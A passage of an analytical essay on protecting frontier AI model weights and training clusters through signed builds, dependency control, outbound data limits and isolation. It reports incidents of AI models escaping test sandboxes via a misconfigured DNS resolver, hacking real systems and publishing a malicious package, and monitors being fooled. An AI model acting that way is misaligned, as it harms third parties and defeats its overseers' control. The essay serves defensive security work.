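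This is far more than the laboratories have published about their own entry checks, but it has an acknowledged weakness. Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect hostile content from a skilled attacker. If the screener is a language model, the attacker can write text designed to mislead it. For example, a code comment might give a plausible reason why a strange function is harmless. A model might accept that reason where a tired human would find the comment odd, though the reverse is also possible.

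The number of changes makes all of this harder. An integrated weapons code is used for decades, and its team may be content to bring in new versions a few times a day. An AI company runs many experiments at once, each with its own changes. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so carefully reading a change takes people more time than writing it. If a company makes 1,000 changes a day and a person needs ten minutes to read each, the reading takes 167 hours, or 21 people working full eight-hour days. Requiring two readers per change raises that to 42 people, and if AI programmers then make ten times as many changes, the company needs more than 400.

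The company can't read everything with the same care, so it has to choose what people read and find other defences for the rest.

### Signatures, second readers and small programs

Signing is the easiest defence to automate. A build is the finished program that a computer produces from source code and libraries. The company's build system calculates a short fingerprint H(m) of the build m and signs it with a private key:

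s = Sign(private key, H(m)).

The cluster holds the matching public key, recalculates the fingerprint from the file that arrived, and runs the file only if the signature matches. Sandia's container mirror does a similar check with a keyed checksum, but both sides hold the same secret key, so anyone who steals it from either side can forge a package. The cluster's public key can only be used to check signatures, so someone who stole it couldn't use it to sign a build.

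Like Sandia's checksum, a signature can't reveal tampering that happened before the signing. If an attacker has altered the source code or controls the build machine, the company will sign the attacker's version. One remedy for a compromised build machine is to build the same source on two separately managed machines and compare the fingerprints of the results before anybody signs. This takes some work, because the builds must come out identical every time, and it doesn't detect tampering with the source code.

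That requires someone at the company to read the code. Two-person approval ordinarily means that one programmer writes a change and another approves it, so two people understand it. When a model writes the change, the engineer who asked for it may only have glanced at it. The rule could then be satisfied with one careful reader, or with none if the second person relies on a model's summary. A stricter rule would require approval from two people who have read the change and did not ask for it. This would be practical for a small part of the company's code.

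Two readers also guard against a dishonest employee or a stolen account, as the second authorisation did at the laboratories after the Wen Ho Lee case. Federal guidance suggests rotating these duties, because two people who always approve each other's work can collude more easily. Thiergart and colleagues, who build on that guidance, recommend enforcing the two-person rule cryptographically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must hold the highest internal clearance.

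Outside libraries need separate treatment because the company's engineers don't write them and usually don't read them. A dependency mirror is a company's own store of the packages its code uses. It lets the cluster build programs without reaching the internet and ensures that everybody uses the same copies. But if the mirror updates automatically, it can deliver a poisoned package to everybody. A safer mirror accepts only versions whose fingerprints somebody has approved, and holds new ones back for a week or two in case others discover a problem first. Urgent security repairs then need a faster route, and an attacker may try to pass off a malicious package as one of these repairs.

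The most promising way to cut the reading is to limit how much code can do serious harm. If a careful reader covers 200 lines an hour, a million lines would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's work. A program of 5,000 lines, about the length of LULESH, would take 25 hours, so two people could each read all of it within a week. The company might therefore let only one short program load, save and copy the weights, have several people read every change to it, and let the experimental code call it only for a few permitted operations.

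This works better for using a model than for training one, because the experimental part of training is often the part that changes the weights. It is also vulnerable to what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which operations that are each permitted extract the data when combined. For example, a program that may add two numbers and report whether a result is positive can work out any hidden number by adding different amounts to it and checking the result each time. One approach they consider promising in the draft is to restrict the processors to larger combined operations that somebody has verified in advance, both singly and in combination. They expect this to complicate the programmers' work.

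### A build tool that leaked keys

A March 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a small free tool for the code-hosting site GitHub, shows how these defences serve different purposes. The tool lists which files a programmer has changed, so that an automated system can select which tests to run. More than 23,000 projects used it. Attackers altered the tool and then moved its existing version labels to the altered code. A project that requested a version it had used safely for months now received the attackers' version. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that the tool exposed access keys, private cryptographic keys and other secrets. It printed them in the projects' build logs, some of which were public.

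Two-person approval would not have protected an AI developer that used this tool to prepare builds for an isolated cluster, because the company's own code had not changed and there was nothing new to approve. A one-way link would have carried the resulting builds in as usual, all with valid signatures. If the signing key was on the build machine, the attackers might also have found it in the log and signed a build of their own.

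A store of packages with approved fingerprints would have stopped the attack, because the altered tool kept its old label but had a different fingerprint. A rule against running outside tools on any machine that holds the signing key would also have stopped it. Both measures appeal to a company with too few people to review code, because neither requires anyone to recognise malicious code. They fail if the first version the company approves is already malicious.

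If the tool had run inside the cluster, isolation would have stopped this particular attack. The altered tool downloaded the script that collected the secrets each time it ran, and the download would have failed without an internet connection. An attacker could avoid the download by packing the whole script into the tool, which would then print the secrets to a log. Outsiders couldn't see that log as long as it stayed inside the cluster, but logs are among the first things that engineers want to send out.

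### Training without the live internet

AI developers are still some way from the isolation that Thiergart and colleagues describe. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, judges the leading companies' security to be roughly equivalent to SL3. In an essay for IFP, a think tank, some of the people behind the RAND report propose a national sprint towards SL5. According to a staff profile from MATS, a research training programme, the task force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief contributed to the task force's draft, though that doesn't mean they endorse it.

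OpenAI made the clearest recent change in practice, largely because of what its own models had done. On 20 September 2026 an internal research model exploited a misconfigured DNS resolver, the service that looks up the addresses of websites, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, explains the precautions the company now takes. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, OpenAI considers training without direct access to the live internet the most responsible course for now, given the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It has cut its training clusters off from the internet in both the network and the underlying cloud systems.

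The models still practise browsing. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, explains that they use a stored version of the web. Storing it brings in a large amount of other people's text, which could include a hostile page. But the page can't change after OpenAI has saved it, and the model can't use it to send anything to the page's owner.

"No live internet access" is a weaker condition than full isolation. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, explains that its offline environments still need some outside connections for measurements, logs and authentication. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese account of the October post, describes a test of these connections. Researchers gave an AI agent full control of a host machine, along with source code and documents about weaknesses.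 The agent reached the measurement service through a connection the firewall allowed, then got that service to fetch an outside web address. OpenAI says it has fixed the faults it found.

The test gave the agent unusual advantages, but imported code could have some of them too. A malicious library runs inside the cluster, and its author can take time to study the public parts of the system. Livermore's one-way link has no return connection of this kind for an attacker to abuse.

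The two systems also guard against different dangers. The laboratories want to stop anyone from taking secrets out, while OpenAI's rule mainly restricts what a model can reach during training. An engineer could obey that rule and still write the training code on a laptop connected to the internet, and an attacker who got into the laptop might never need to break through the cluster's firewall. OpenAI's practice is therefore evidence that a company can train leading models without the live internet, but much weaker evidence that it could do so with only a one-way link.

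OpenAI has also prepared for its barriers to fail. It concedes that it can't guarantee they will hold against more capable models, and it continually uses its strongest models to attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops the output if the system itself breaks down. That is fast enough to interrupt a model that is exploring a network, but a bad build may change the weights for weeks before anyone notices it and can decide to intervene.

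## What may leave a cluster that holds the weights

Engineers who train a model on an isolated cluster still need to know how the training is going. At a weapons laboratory, two people would read each file before it left. A training cluster produces too many files for that, but the weights, which an AI developer most wants to keep secret, are so large that they are harder to smuggle out than a laboratory's secrets.

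### What the engineers need back

The most basic result is the loss curve. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and the curve shows how it changes during training. If the cluster records four bytes at each of 100,000 steps, the whole curve takes up 400 kilobytes.

Evaluation scores are the model's results on tests, such as the share of programming problems it solves. Five hundred scores would fit in 2 kilobytes.

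Error logs vary much more in size. If each of 20,000 processors writes 10 kilobytes when a program crashes, the log comes to 200 megabytes, or about 67,000 pages. Most of the processors will probably report the same error, so a program inside the cluster can send out one copy of each distinct message with a count.

Engineers also read sample answers from the partly trained model, because a model can score well on tests and still write badly. A thousand answers of 2,000 characters each take up 2 megabytes. Finally, the trained model has to leave if the company wants to run it somewhere else.

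| Output | Example size | What a person can do | What a program can do | Does a size limit help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curves | 400 KB | Notice an odd shape | Check the format and round the numbers | Yes |
| Evaluation scores | 2 KB | Read them all | Check the format and round the numbers | Yes |
| Error logs | 200 MB per crash | Read one copy of each message | Remove repeats and search for known secrets | Yes, once the repeats are gone |
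| Sample outputs | 2 MB | Read a selection | Screen all of them, imperfectly | Yes |
| Trained model | 2 TB | Approve the transfer | Check that the copy is exact | No, because the model has to exceed it |

Small files can be sensitive too. A loss curve could show a competitor how well a new training method works, even if it doesn't reveal the method. A program that checks file formats can't determine which measurements are secret, so someone at the company has to decide that in advance.

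### The advantage of a large secret

Take a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, or 2 terabytes. If M is the size of the model and L is the outward data limit, a cap on how much data may leave in a day, then carrying out a full copy takes at least

T = M / L

days. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, that is 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, it is 20 days.

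Weapons data is much smaller than model weights. The archives that Wen Ho Lee moved at Los Alamos held a library of weapons design codes and data in a little over 800 megabytes, so all of it could have left on the first day under the stricter limit. A size limit that protects weights well would therefore barely protect weapon designs, so the laboratories need people to read what leaves.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 piece from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explores this idea. It contrasts weights with emails and source code, which are small enough to steal quickly. Its author, who isn't a security expert, guessed there was a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply force thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defence.

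A size limit is attractive partly because it is simple to enforce, since a device only has to count bits without interpreting them. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to impose the cap, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody has noticed. Redwood Research's essay suggests putting several independent counters on the same cable, some made by different manufacturing processes in case one has a hidden fault.

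A slow theft also gives the company longer to notice it. If monitors have a 1% chance of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needs 20 days escapes detection 82% of the time, while one who needs 2,000 days escapes about twice in a billion attempts. The second figure is unrealistically low because the calculation assumes each day is an independent chance of detection, when a monitor that can't detect a particular kind of traffic one day probably won't detect it the next.

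### What a size limit doesn't protect

A thief may not need a full-sized copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimated that attackers could compress a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, which could shorten a theft from months to days. At 1 gigabyte a day, a compressed copy of our 2-terabyte model would take 20 to 125 days to steal.

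The company should therefore base its limit on the smallest useful copy. For a copy 100 times smaller to take 2,000 days to send out, the limit would have to be 10 megabytes a day. The loss curve, scores and sample outputs in the table total about 2.4 megabytes, so they would still fit. The error log would fit only after a program removed the repeats.

A partial copy can be enough for a thief who already has the rest. Companies often adapt an existing model by training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. For a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, a typical adapter has two thin grids, 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000. Together they hold 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million, or about 0.3%. At that ratio, the adapter for a 2-terabyte model would be 6.4 gigabytes, and a thief could move it out within a week at 1 gigabyte a day. A size limit gives much less protection to a company that starts from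 a public model and trains only an adapter than to one that trains all the weights itself.

Descriptions of training methods are smaller still. An important method might fit on one page, or about 3 kilobytes, so even the limit of 10 megabytes a day would allow more than 3,000 such pages to leave daily. Protecting methods therefore depends mostly on controlling who learns them and reading the text that leaves.

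Someone can also imitate a model by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts an attempt as successful if it uses roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the imitating model clearly better at tasks Anthropic considers high-risk, according to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026). At 20,000 characters each, 10,000 transcripts would take up 200 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the size of our model.

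Anthropic's defence changes the text that leaves the cluster rather than limiting its volume. With Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, the company gives users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original and shortens some of the text between actions. Other models that Anthropic trained on the altered transcripts improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company describes the defence as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round it.

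The danger that someone will imitate a model from its outputs is smaller for a training cluster than for a public service, because customers can't query a model that is still inside the cluster. An imitator would have only the sample outputs that engineers send out.

### Fixed numbers and free text

A report in a fixed format is the easiest output to control. A program could send out 50 whole numbers a minute, each from 0 to 999, covering the loss, the training speed and the condition of the machines. In a day, these reports could carry at most

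50 × log₂(1,000) × 1,440 ≈ 720,000 bits,

or about 90 kilobytes. Even the copy that is 100 times smaller than our model would take some 600 years to leave this way. The program at the exit should read the numbers and write a new report from them, because forwarding the original file could let out anything else it contained.

But 90 kilobytes is about 30 pages of text, so a dishonest engineer could use fixed-format reports to send out a training method, though not a model.

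Free-text logs are harder to control because nobody can list in advance what they will contain. A single line may include a file name, a setting or a piece of the training data.

The company could reduce the amount of text leaving the cluster by numbering every error message in its code. The cluster would send out only the number and a few measured values, and engineers outside would look up the wording in their own copy of the code. A person would read messages without a number, up to a daily quota. At a page a minute, a quota of 60 pages would take about an hour.

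In this review, a program can check that every number is in the correct range without getting tired, while a person who knows the work can recognise that an innocent-looking sentence describes the company's best method. But people are not always the better judges. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings from Anthropic's monitors about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use for longer.

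In practice, programs have to select which records people read. Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents sends about 50 records a week to human researchers, according to rud.is. This keeps the human work manageable, but people never see the records that the program wrongly clears.

Neither kind of reviewer can reliably find data that somebody has hidden in ordinary-looking text or numbers. Limiting how much hidden data could get through is more practical. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to do this for a model's answers. The method estimates how likely each piece of text is to have come from running the model correctly, and uses that to calculate how much data an attacker could hide in normal traffic. It is meant to counter attackers who have tampered with the software that runs the model. It doesn't help if the model has learned to reveal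 its own weights, because running the model correctly would then produce the revealing text.

### Limits now in use

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. They were among more than 100 security controls that it introduced with Claude Opus 4. The security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they weren't that low yet.

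Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems. That may be one of the main early benefits, because a company can't set a tight limit until it knows how much of its outgoing traffic it needs.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the limits first among ten notable controls. The report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte", so an example of 2 terabytes is about right. It claims only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect. According to the report, Anthropic's protections are not meant to stop state-backed attackers that specifically target the company or insiders who have lasting access to the weights. The limits were still on the list in August, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, according to rud.is.

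By the end of August, Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This works well with a size limit, because an attacker can then send data only over approved routes, where counters measure how much leaves.

Anthropic has not published the limit itself. The public version of its safety roadmap leaves out some details of the company's protections to avoid helping attackers. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether stealing a model would take 20 days or five years.

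### Tests that were connected to the internet

A limit on what leaves a cluster works only if the company has actually put it in place. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some hacking tests it believed were sealed off were connected to the internet. In each test, a Claude model was told to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information, and that it had no internet access.

The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that had built the test environments. Models broke into real organisations' systems, and one model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and neither had the two organisations that Anthropic initially reached.

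Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. The first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but the AI agent used to find the relevant records missed some. In August, staff gathering records for outside investigators found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other cases as serious as the first four.

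So at least one test had an open connection about six months before anybody realised. A direct check would have taken much less work than searching 481 million records. Before each test, a program inside the environment could try to contact several outside addresses and stop the test if any of them responded. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one defence, the environment's configuration, and now asks its partners to verify it before every test. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

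Recording traffic outside the test environment would also help, because a wrong setting inside it can't affect the record. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs, who was responsible for reviewing them, and whether anyone had seen unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July. The office complained that the company's earlier reply hadn't answered the question about traffic.

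Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents didn't put any weights at risk, because the tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. But a company could make the same mistake with a training cluster, especially if one organisation builds the cluster and another uses it.

A size limit would have done little to prevent them, because passwords and attack commands are tiny. One gigabyte is enough for a million commands of a kilobyte each. When the danger is what a model might do outside the cluster, the default block on outgoing traffic is therefore at least as important as the size limit.

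Anthropic also ran its newer monitors on the incident records. The monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the malicious package because that reasoning led them to treat the internet in the test as simulated. A language model that reviews outgoing logs could be misled in the same way. A device that only counts bytes is safe from this, but the company still has to test it, for example by trying to exceed the limit with harmless data. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard includes regular tests of this kind.

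### Copies for customers

A company that sells access to a model must put the weights on the computers that serve its customers. In February 2026 Anthropic was offering its main models through its own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and government versions on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. A thief can look for the least secure of these other sites, however well the training cluster protects the original. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because it keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies.

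A stolen copy of the weights also comes without most of the company's safeguards. The public model Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only invited users can reach, but Fable 5 runs with more programs that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

The company can move the model out of the training cluster without raising the limit on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues propose using encrypted physical media for anything larger than the limit, much as OpenAI carried the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in briefcases. The company could send the decryption key separately and require two people to approve the shipment. The receiving site would then check that the copy's fingerprint matches the original's.

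Serving customers sends out far more data than training does. If 100 million people each receive 3,000 characters a day, the service sends out 300 gigabytes of text daily, and more data in a week than the model contains. A limit on outgoing data high enough to allow this traffic would do little to protect the weights.

Compression could allow a tighter limit on outgoing data. In the scheme Redwood Research describes, the strong model stays at an inner site, and a weaker model that the company could accept losing runs at both the inner and outer sites. The weaker model predicts each next word, so the inner site needs to send only the information required to correct its predictions. The outer site then reconstructs the answer for the customer.

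*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such compression can go. The next table applies its results to a model with a trillion weights that writes 20 trillion tokens in its lifetime. The model would read about as many in training under the rule of thumb in Redwood Research's essay, 20 tokens per weight.

| How the answers leave | Bits per token | Lifetime total | Compared with the 2 TB model |
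|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 80 TB | 40 times as large |
| Exact compression, as measured | About 1.5 | 3.8 TB | Nearly twice as large |
| Shorter rewrite, then compression, as measured | About 0.5 | 1.3 TB | About two-thirds as large |
| Redwood Research's optimistic guess | 0.1 | 0.25 TB | One-eighth as large |

On these figures, a company could answer all its customers while sending out less data than a full copy of the weights. But the third row depends on customers accepting shorter answers, and a popular model might write ten times as many tokens. The smaller copies that Brown and colleagues describe would also fit easily within any of these totals. The limit would still make theft harder, because real answers would take up most of the permitted traffic.

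Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much stricter arrangement, in which a strong model sends out only ten yes-or-no answers to questions from a weaker model outside. On the harder tests, the weaker model then solved 7% to 38% of the problems that it had failed but the strong model could solve. Much of that gain came from asking the questions. On competition mathematics, the weaker model did better when it answered its own questions (11%) than when the strong model answered them (7%). The strong model was also given the correct solution, which it wouldn't have in real use. I doubt that many customers would accept a service this restricted, though it might suit a model too dangerous to serve in any other way.

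Isolating the training cluster is still useful when copies of the model will later run elsewhere. It protects the model during the months of training and testing, when customers don't yet have it and a competitor would gain most from stealing it. It also protects models that are never sold, such as research models and versions saved before safety training. Someone who steals a copy from a serving site gets one finished model, but not the training code, data or records of failed experiments that would help them build the next one. If an attacker alters a copy at a serving site, the company can detect the change by comparing it with the original.

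A company that releases each model within days of finishing it has less to protect, and so less to gain, than one that keeps its strongest models for its own research.
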